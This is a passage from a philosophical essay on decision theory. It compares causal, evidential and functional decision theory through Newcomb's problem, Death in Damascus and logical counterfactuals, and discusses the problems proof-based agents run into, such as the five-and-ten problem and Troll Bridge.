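A causal theorist can accept all four steps. Binding herself before the scan causally affects the prediction, whereas nothing the agent does affects the lesion, and this explains both of her answers without subjunctive dependence. After the scan she can't affect the prediction either, so she refuses both offers. To justify taking one box, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, which their argument doesn't supply, that the link between her choice and the prediction still counts when she can no longer influence the prediction. Their argument does show that Gibbard and Harper's renaming leaves something out, since the two problems look the same only to an agent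 who first faces them after the scan.

### A perfect predictor who fails

The second argument is about the hypotheticals themselves. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. A CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, and someone asks what would have happened if she had taken only one. She assumes the opaque box would still have been empty and answers that she would have left with nothing, but that could only happen if the predictor had made a mistake.

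1. To assess her acts, a CDT agent holds the prediction fixed.
2. For at least one of her acts, this gives a hypothetical in which the prediction is wrong.
3. She is certain that the prediction is right.
4. An agent shouldn't choose by a hypothetical that breaks a connection she is certain of, if she could use one that keeps it.
5. So she shouldn't choose by CDT's hypotheticals.

Premise 4 is too strong. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent might be certain that she only ever takes the $100 when a ray strikes her, and she should still take it, so the premise must be limited to a particular kind of connection. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that EDT agents preserve correlations with no mechanism behind them, which suggests limiting it to connections that have a mechanism. But a causal theorist will say that only the mechanisms by which the act has effects matter. She may add that a predictor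 who never errs might still have erred. So the argument needs a case in which CDT's hypotheticals lead to a choice that even a causal theorist would regret.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case based on Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus". Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. The world is deterministic, and Death finds people using an appointment book based on perfect predictions of what they will do. The agent can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and she survives only if Death goes to the wrong city.

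An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever she goes, so she saves the $1,000 and stays. A CDT agent has trouble making up her mind. If she expects to stay, she believes that Death will be in Damascus, and with that fixed she would do better in Aleppo. As soon as she expects to flee, she would do better in Damascus. Joyce's solution is that she should adjust her beliefs until both acts look equally good. With *q* as her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus, CDT values the acts as follows:

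- Stay: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

These are equal when *q* is 0.5005. If she then chooses between the cities at random with matching probabilities, she goes to Aleppo 49.95% of the time and dies there, having also lost $1,000.

The problem gets worse in a variant devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, where the agent can buy a truly random coin to choose her city. In Levinstein and Soares's version, which simplifies the numbers, survival is worth $1,000, travel is free, and the coin costs $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She will certainly die if she declines it, but has an even chance of living if she buys it.

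| Option | What she believes will follow | Value to a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a city herself | Certain death: $0 | At least $500 |
| Buy the coin | An even chance of survival: $499 | $499 |

CDT gives staying a value of (1 − *q*) × $1,000 and fleeing a value of *q* × $1,000. These add up to $1,000, so one of them must be worth at least $500. She keeps her dollar, even though she knows she will die as a result.

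Gibbard and Harper accept that in such cases the agent will wish she had chosen differently, whatever she does. That fairly describes choosing between the cities, but it doesn't explain why she should turn down the coin. Levinstein and Soares concede that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case meant to count against every standard version. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If Death meets her there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

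| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either city in every column, so an agent who holds Death's location fixed won't climb, and she gets $0. An FDT agent climbs and gets $500.

CDT's refusal to buy the coin is a serious problem for the theory, and harder to excuse than two-boxing. But an EDT agent also buys the coin and climbs the mountain, so these cases support keeping the link between act and prediction without showing what kind of link it is. The case for FDT rests on combining them with the cosmic ray problem to show that a good theory has to keep some correlations and drop others. Subjunctive dependence is a proposed way to sort them, and it is useful only if people can apply it.

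### Which correlations count

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that they can. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) points out that a predictor can set up a Newcomb problem without modelling anyone, as long as she beats chance. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English take two. She might know how the agent chose in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats all of these as mere correlations and recommends taking two boxes, even though one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction.

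Defenders of FDT mostly accept this result. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who goes only by eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and say that a blue-eyed FDT agent should take two. This seems right, because leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't change the agent's eye colour. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to come from how the predictor worked. That may be true of people who were impressed by her track record, but it is less true of those who were impressed by the thought that she had foreseen their reasoning.

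Another example from Levinstein and Soares is harder to reconcile with this one. Death might know nothing about the agent's algorithm and simply look her up in a reliable appointment book, yet they still count the entry, unlike her eye colour, as depending on her decision procedure. Reliability can't explain the difference, because eye colour is a reliable sign too. Presumably the entry would have been different if she had been going to decide differently, while her eyes would not. But this only repeats the definition, and to apply it we would have to know how the entry got into the book and whether something modelled her along the way.

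Many cases fall between eye colour and a full simulation. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that inclines people to take one box and also, by some blind process, puts money in box B. FDT treats it like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In a variant, another agent checks for the condition and fills the box if she finds it. She is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. If we gradually make her less aware of what she is doing, the recommendation must switch to two boxes at some point, even though hardly anything about the case has changed.

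Several commenters on the critique replied that all decision theories have thresholds. For example, as one hotel slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point switch to another. Their comparison is weak because the traveller switches when the hotels are almost equally good, so little is at stake. In MacAskill's series, the value of leaving the $1,000 behind goes from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of hundreds of thousands of dollars in one step.

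A better reply uses a footnote in which Levinstein and Soares let the agent spread her probability over several graphs. Let *d* be the probability she gives to the prediction depending on her output. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box gains her $979,000 if the prediction depends on her output and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't. She should take one box once *d* is above about 0.1%, and the expected gain rises smoothly as *d* increases. This also weakens the objection about nationality and past behaviour, since even a slight suspicion that the predictor has captured some of her reasoning would be enough to justify taking one box.

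The reply assumes that there is a fact for her to be unsure about, and MacAskill denies that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad, but they compute the same function in different notations if the sign marks positive numbers there. He thinks nothing about the machines settles whether they compute the same function, and nothing about an agent and a simulation of her settles it for them either.

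The notation seems to be a lesser difficulty. One commenter imagined a simulation that answers in French, and pointed out that only some interpretations are relevant to the problem. The predictor fills the box when the simulation ends in one state and leaves it empty when it ends in another, and this fixes which state counts as "one box". MacAskill also objects that almost all accounts of computation allow a physical process to run many functions at once, because its states can be mapped onto many different calculations. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function. If we then supposed that her output were different, the economy would have to be different too, which is absurd.

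Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, agreed in a reply to MacAskill that a successful account mustn't have this consequence, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also thinks that FDT needs facts about which computation is running, as does anyone who thinks that suffering is a matter of what a brain computes. That shared need is a reason to hope for an account of those facts, but it doesn't provide one.

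Near-copies would still be a problem even if we had one. Programs that differ by a single line can compute different functions, and people are never exact copies of each other. Levinstein and Soares want the output of a decent approximation of an agent to vary with the agent's own output, but they acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of the similarity this requires. Without one, an FDT agent often can't complete her calculation. Suppose she is 80% confident that her partner in a prisoner's dilemma will choose as she does. Some of this agreement may come from shared reasoning and some from, say, a similar upbringing, but only the part from shared reasoning belongs in her graph. She could suppose, as in the despot case, that her partner runs her function with some probability and something unrelated otherwise, though a chance of being exactly alike is not obviously the same as being partly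 alike.

Demski defends FDT by noting that CDT also starts from a graph that somebody has to supply. Demski also suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally separate. The comparison is limited because Pearl has worked out how to recover causal structure from observation and experiment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call doing the same for subjunctive dependence perhaps the largest open problem in the field.

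### Getting there with causes alone

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that ordinary causation can determine what depends on a decision procedure, which would be a simpler account. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but now claims that CDT recommends one box once we separate the decision from the act. The usual graph has a node for taking the boxes. Spohn adds a node upstream of it for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If the agent is decided early enough, ordinary causal arrows run from this node to both the act and the prediction.

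Spohn's clearest illustration is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you make up your mind only at noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you are decided before midnight, in a sense that rules out reconsidering, that one decision causes both the payment and the drinking. According to Spohn, you should decide to drink, and then drink.

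Spohn also uses a version of the smoking case to separate lesions from predictors. If a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes the cancer, by some route other than smoking, you should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the case of the harmful desire, because the decision brings about the prediction. On his view, then, you should one-box, and you may as well smoke in the gene case. FDT gives the same answers, but Spohn reaches them without appealing to functions.

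Most people in Newcomb's problem start thinking about it in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn answers this difficulty by saying that a rational agent may have been committed to one box all along and merely discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Someone who thinks the agent is still free to decide at the boxes will put the decision after the prediction, and then CDT recommends two boxes as usual. If Spohn is right about when she decides, her success comes from an early commitment that she never knowingly made.

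Copies are another test, since my decision doesn't cause my twin's. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn extends the approach to the prisoner's dilemma and argues that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even in a single round. A causal account of this presumably requires the players to have some shared history, which the makers of the two distant calculators lack.

Hedden (2023) takes another approach in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, holding that an agent should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if she performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. What an act causes can differ from what would happen only if it were performed. If two people each do enough to bring about a good result, each may be a cause of it although it would have happened without her. An act can also constitute an outcome instead of causing it. A case that Levinstein and Soares discuss can serve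 as an example. An agent could press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. On their reading, being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, so she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, although pressing it wouldn't make her one.

One commenter on MacAskill's critique thought that Hedden's theory looked like a version of FDT, since "if I took one box, my simulation would too" can be true without either choice causing the other. Whether the theory agrees with FDT depends on which conditionals are true. People who evaluate such conditionals usually hold the past fixed, in which case the contents of the box don't change and Hedden's agent takes both boxes. Not everyone agrees that the theory is new. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that the earliest versions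 of CDT, whose proponents also took both boxes, used counterfactuals and scarcely mentioned causation, which later writers emphasized.

Determinism makes it harder to hold the past fixed. If the past and the laws of nature together settle what an agent does, then she could have acted otherwise only if the past or the laws had been different. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives the example of Simone, who can bet on a claim about the past that she is 99% confident is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she also knows that the claim, together with the laws of nature, implies that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, since she can't affect the past, even though she could win only by breaking a law of nature.

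Sandgren and Williamson propose a repair called "Selective Causal Decision Theory". The agent first excludes every combination of act and state that she knows would violate the laws. She then rescales her probabilities for each act over the remaining states and calculates as a CDT agent would. On this calculation, Simone loses $10 if she bets and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses. Some causal theorists think no repair is needed. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against such cases from Ahmed and Adam Elga, in part by treating the laws as predictors. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, looks for conditionals that require neither a break in the laws nor a different past.

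Sandgren and Williamson still recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is right 99% of the time, because she can be wrong without any law of nature being broken. Their rule seems to give a different answer if she is infallible because the past and the laws settle both her prediction and the act. It would then rule out taking one box when B is empty and taking both when B is full, so taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,000. In Death in Damascus, it would rule out every escape except by the coin, so the agent would buy a coin if one were available and otherwise stay at home. This answers the argument about perfect predictors without using subjunctive dependence. But the basic form of the rule applies only when the agent is certain of a violation. If the predictor has even a one-in-a-million chance of a lawful error, the rule excludes nothing and the agent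 takes both boxes, whereas an FDT agent takes one box either way.

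## Reasoning about outputs a function cannot have

An FDT agent who knew exactly which predictors and copies depend on her decision function would still have to work out what would follow if the function returned a different output. A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If hers returns "one box" given what she has seen, it could no more have returned "two boxes" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. A claim about what would be true if it had returned "two boxes" is a logical counterfactual, and also a counterpossible, which is a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true.

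The standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, uses possible worlds, or complete ways that things could have been. "If she had missed the train, she would have been late" is true if she is late in the worlds most like ours in which she misses it. Lewis counts every counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is true in no possible world, as trivially true because no world provides a counterexample. If an agent's function cannot return "two boxes", then "If my function returned 'two boxes', I would get $1,001,000" and "If my function returned 'two boxes', I would get nothing" are both true, so she can't use such conditionals to rank her options.

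Some philosophers accept that all counterpossibles are true. Timothy Williamson argues that a few seem false only because we judge them by a rule of thumb that works for ordinary conditionals. Others think false ones are easy to find. Squaring the circle is mathematically impossible, but in an example from Daniel Nolan, it seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it.

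To allow for false counterpossibles, Nolan and others add impossible worlds, where mathematical falsehoods and even contradictions can be true. They still evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. An FDT agent could use the closest impossible world in which her function returns "two boxes", but her reasoning needs box B to be empty there.

Whether she does depends on what "closest" means. In one impossible world, her function and the predictor's model of it both return "two boxes", which keeps the rule that equal computations give equal results. In another, her function returns "two boxes" but the model still returns "one box", which keeps more of the physical facts. FDT requires the first world to be closer, and appealing to impossible worlds doesn't by itself establish that it is.

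It is also unclear how much logic should hold in these worlds. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so if all of classical logic held in a contradictory world, every statement would be true there. To avoid this, someone has to decide which inferences still hold, including whether the model's output still implies that the box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. They add that an FDT agent only needs answers to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has worked out her own output and then considers a different one is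 supposing something she knows to be false.

### Asking about a different function

The agent could try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different function. She would work out how well she would do with each function on a list of alternatives, then take the action that the best one outputs. Each supposition describes a possible world, because her brain could have computed a different function.

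Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, *d*. If the agent imagines only that her body now runs a one-boxing function, the forecast about *d* stays the same, and leaving the $1,000 gains her nothing. To get FDT's answer, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts *d* forecasts as if *d* behaved like the one-boxing function. But *d* doesn't behave that way, so she is again supposing that a function has an output it can't have.

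The escape works better if she imagines having run the other function since before the scan. The predictor would then have scanned a one-boxer and filled box B, and nothing in this scenario is impossible. But a CDT agent considers the same scenario when she decides whether to bind herself before the scan. It also doesn't help with a twin who came to run *d* independently, because changing one agent's history doesn't change the other's output. So FDT most clearly needs counterpossibles when agents run the same function but have no shared history.

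### Searching for proofs

A shorter version of Soares and Fallenstein's paper, published in 2015, presents counterpossibles as the central problem and describes two attempts to handle them. One uses a graph with logical as well as causal arrows, like the graph in the FDT formula. To draw it, an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent might copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise.

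The other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. If the environment is a program, E, an agent with program A can try to prove, for each option, what E returns if A returns that option. The proofs have to account for any copies or models of A inside E, so nobody needs to identify these beforehand. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and about what PA itself can prove.

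The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. One with a false first part is therefore true whatever follows, so this approach has the same triviality problem as the possible-worlds account. Proof-based agents can still choose sensibly as long as they can't prove in advance which option they will reject.

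Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what goes wrong otherwise, using a very easy decision called the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The environment, U, returns the value of the bill that the agent takes. The agent has the source code of both programs and follows these instructions:

1. Spend a long time searching for a proof in PA of a statement of the form "if A returns 5, U returns *x*, and if A returns 10, U returns *y*".
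2. On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5 bill over the $10 bill, even though the procedure looks safe because each bill is worth its face value.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that whenever PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", PA also proves P. So PA cannot prove that its proofs are reliable in general, only that they are reliable for statements it can prove anyway.

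Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
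6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, but P is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it leads to $0, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent has made no logical error to discover.

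Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because this agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A more even-handed agent would act on the first proof it found about both bills. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the true values are very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the environment becomes harder to analyse, so if we rewrite U in a more complicated way that always gives the same result, the agent finds the spurious proof first. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

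People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might make the strange prediction that she'd have to be blind to take the $5, but she still expects the $5 to be worse and takes the $10. According to *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals*, a repair proposed on LessWrong, the formal agent's mistake is to infer an act's value from the fact that it chose the act.

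### Preventing the agent from knowing its choice

The usual remedy is the "chicken rule". If the agent proves that it won't take some option, it takes that option at once. As long as PA is consistent, no such proof exists, because the agent's response would make its conclusion false.

The rule also blocks the spurious proof at step 2. A proof of P now makes the agent return 5 only if PA has not also proved that the agent won't return 10, and PA can't prove that it hasn't. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that some statement is unprovable in PA would prove that PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The argument therefore stops before it reaches Löb's theorem.

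To apply the rule to every possible proof, the agent must know whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite list. No ordinary program can always find this out. Theorists therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to check a program that searches for a proof and stops only if it finds one. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice, not to write a program that could be run.

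Their procedure has no separate chicken rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it checks whether PA proves that some policy leads to that outcome, and it returns the first such policy it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10 and might check the $5 bill first. PA could prove that taking the $5 yields $10 only if it proved that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the procedure would then return the $5, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so the procedure goes on to the $10 bill, finds the obvious proof, and takes it. Searching from the best outcome down has the same effect as the chicken rule, because any option the agent provably rejects would provably lead to the best outcome.

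This protects only an agent that uses the procedure on itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply it to a program that always returns "Low", where "High" would yield 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it also proves that returning "Medium" would yield 3. The procedure may therefore name "Medium" as the program's best option. There may be no sensible answer here, since it is unclear what it would mean for such a program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, to choose anything else.

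A game from Slepnev, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss, raises a different problem. A person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person. She can't simulate the agent, but she knows it will predict her, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she writes 9, so it writes 1. Its proofs are correct, but it gets less than she does because it treats her number as fixed, while she relies on its number responding to hers.

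The procedure also needs a proof of exactly what each policy leads to, so it is unsuitable when outcomes depend on chance or when other agents are trying to prove things about the agent at the same time. A more general method would use probabilities.

### Probabilities for logical facts

In ordinary probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1. An agent that knows its own code is therefore certain of its output, so it can't condition on any other output. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that would condition on the decision function's output, but they set it aside because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

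A theory of logical uncertainty could help by giving probabilities to logical statements that the agent hasn't yet settled. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including unproved conjectures and statements about the results of long computations or its own future probabilities, and improves them over time. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It can therefore learn patterns in the results of computations long before it could finish them.

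An agent could use these probabilities to estimate the payoff of each option, conditional on taking it, and choose the option with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that such an agent isn't guaranteed to settle on the $10, because it never observes the results of options it doesn't take. If the market wrongly predicts that taking the $10 pays nothing, the agent takes the $5, and no trader can profit by correcting the prediction.

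Forcing the agent to experiment would provide the missing observations. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random option with a small probability, epsilon. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing this with a softer version of the chicken rule, under which the agent does something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

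In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would soon learn what a $10 bill is worth. The method is less suitable when others predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might pay well, because the interviewer either couldn't foresee it or would overlook it as an anomaly. But if she were disposed to steal, she wouldn't get the job.

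Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's habits perfectly but not its experiments. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both, and $1,000,000 otherwise. It learns that taking both pays better and makes this its habit. The predictor then leaves box B empty, so experimenting with one box pays nothing and the agent keeps taking both. The agent has accurately observed what happens when it departs from its habit, but it needs to know what would happen if its habit were different.

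### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a harder test for these methods, which the LessWrong post *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, taking another route through a stream is worth 0, and crossing when a troll blows up the bridge is worth −10. The troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

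The agent proves what it can about the payoff of each option and takes the one with the highest payoff it can prove. Working within PA, we can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that PA proves "crossing leads to −10".
2. Given how the agent works, it would cross only if PA also proved that crossing leads to something better, namely 0 or 10.
3. PA then assigns two different payoffs to something the agent actually did, so PA is inconsistent.
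4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does lead to −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent takes the stream.

An agent that relies on proof stays off the bridge because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, even though nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent and that the bridge is therefore safe. The agent can't prove that PA is consistent, and that would be a much more reasonable ground for staying off.

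Using probabilities doesn't always let an agent weigh the risk of crossing. Suppose the agent gives every provable statement probability 1 and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is ever zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. A very similar argument then makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion. If it gave the explosion a 1% chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Since it is certain instead, it would stay away even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001.

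Experience doesn't remove the problem either. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses logical induction and explores at random could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time. It would then find the proof and stop. An ordinary learning program that does no logical reasoning could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough, even if the troll punishes experiments. So the difficulty comes from combining logical reasoning with a rule for acting when the agent is too sure of itself.

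One commenter on the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent could do. The reply argued that a chess player shouldn't reason this way about a move, concluding that only a mad player would make it and that a mad player would go on to lose, because she has to work out where the move leads before she can call it mad.

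The reply is convincing about chess, and it shows how the bridge problem resembles the smoking lesion. Inconsistency would make the agent cross and also make the troll destroy the bridge, much as the lesion leads to both smoking and cancer. An agent that refuses to cross the bridge or to smoke treats the act as evidence of a hidden fault. Proof-based agents and EDT agents both assess an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, a method FDT's supporters criticise in EDT.

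Without the chicken rule, agents fall for spurious proofs in very easy problems, but adding the rule leads them into Troll Bridge, although only in a contrived situation. *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will always be vulnerable to arguments of this kind.

### Newer attempts at repair

One response is to weaken the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referential sentences and three assumptions about belief: that the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes everything its logic proves. Many standard models of knowledge and belief include all three assumptions and become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid the theorem. Such a logic would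 block both the spurious proof and the argument about the bridge, but a theory of choice would still have to specify what happens if the agent does something else.

Another response is to require less proof. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their acts meet certain criteria, but Stuart Armstrong noticed that this obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would keep their own properties as they change or build successors, and sketches positive results for agents that reason with probabilities, including several updateless ones. Troll Bridge shows that using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty that Löb's theorem creates.

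Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, proposes separating two quantities that EDT treats as one: the expected utility conditional on each act, and a counterfactual expectation, which the agent would learn separately and use to choose. Suppose, within the argument about the bridge, that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing must fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay high. It might therefore still cross for a good reason, in which case the troll would not destroy the bridge. The argument then fails, so the agent never finds the proof, and in reality both expectations for crossing can be 10.

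Demski wants the two expectations to agree in practice because he thinks an agent would otherwise be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. He wants the agreement to come from learning, since a rule that always forced it would bring back the failure at the bridge. He hasn't constructed a theory that does this and describes his proposal as a sketch of work in progress.

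### What could make one answer correct

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that logical counterfactuals have no correct answers. When we describe a decision problem from outside, we separate the agent from its environment, so we can substitute different agents and compare the results. The agent inside the problem can't observe any such separation. But intelligent agents do manage to choose well, and calling counterfactuals inventions doesn't explain how.

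If there are correct answers, they might come from the structure of mathematics. On one proposal, the real consequences of supposing that a function has some output are those with short proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an environment that pays 5 for one act and, for a second act, pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The second act looks better to anyone who trusts PA. But the agent's code allows an argument like the one about the bridge, and the proof-length rule then gives the wrong payoff. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that this payoff isn't a real consequence. That seems right, but it means we are judging the mathematical rule by something else, probably our belief about how an agent who chose the second act would fare.

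We can observe how often a predictor is right, but a track record alone doesn't show whether her predictions depend on an agent's reasoning or on the agent's eye colour. We could learn more by giving the predictor many different programs and seeing how her forecasts change. If she responds to what a program would do and ignores the programmer's nationality, she is presumably modelling the program. This is an ordinary causal experiment and doesn't require us to suppose anything impossible. But it shows how her forecasts vary between different functions, while FDT needs to know how they would vary if one function had a different output. To infer this from the experiment, we need a rule about which other functions can stand in for the impossible case.

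A third standard judges counterfactuals by what an agent could learn. Demski compares counterfactuals with probabilities, where theorists made progress by looking for rules of coherence rather than for the single correct belief in each situation. A very permissive theory would have only one rule, that a counterfactual must be right whenever its "if" clause turns out to be true. An agent could then test its counterfactuals by acting on them. It would have to choose its experiments for what they might teach it, since an agent that tried everything at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

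The permissive rule doesn't settle the dispute between FDT and CDT. Demski notes that it allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Experiments don't settle it either, because the payoff of each act can depend on how the agent usually acts. An agent that always takes one box never tests what would happen if it took both. When it finds the million dollars, it can believe that box B would have been empty if it had taken both, or equally that box B would still have been full. Demski uses his Dutch book argument to rule out the belief that it would still have been full, which amounts to siding with EDT about the numbers.

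Infra-Bayesian theories also judge an agent by what it can learn, but they represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across that set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example and claims that both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of the environment.

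One infra-Bayesian construction uses the Nirvana trick to avoid counterpossibles. The agent considers a separate environment for each policy that a perfect predictor might have foreseen, and it receives an infinite reward if it departs from the foreseen policy. Because the agent judges each policy by its worst case, it ignores environments where that policy would earn the infinite reward and considers only the one where the prediction matches. In Newcomb's problem, it then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking two. The agent doesn't have to ask what else its function could have returned, but whoever sets up the environments has already decided that the prediction matches the policy. As Demski points out, an agent may not be able to tell from experiments alone whether it is in such an environment.

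The remaining standard is good results. Troll Bridge uses it when we say that the agent should cross, and so does the five-and-ten problem when we say that it should take the $10. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on it when they write that "Utility has primacy" and give FDT's success as their reason for preferring it. There is nothing circular about testing a general theory by its results. It becomes circular if good results also decide which arrows go into the agent's graph:

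1. An FDT agent takes one box because her graph has an arrow from her function's output to the prediction.
2. The arrow belongs there because agents whose graphs include it do better.
3. They do better because the predictor identifies them as one-boxers at the scan.

On this reading, the arrow only shows which disposition was best to have at the scan. A CDT agent can work that out by ordinary causal reasoning, asking what she would have committed herself to beforehand. The logical counterfactual would then add nothing, and precommitment would explain FDT's success.

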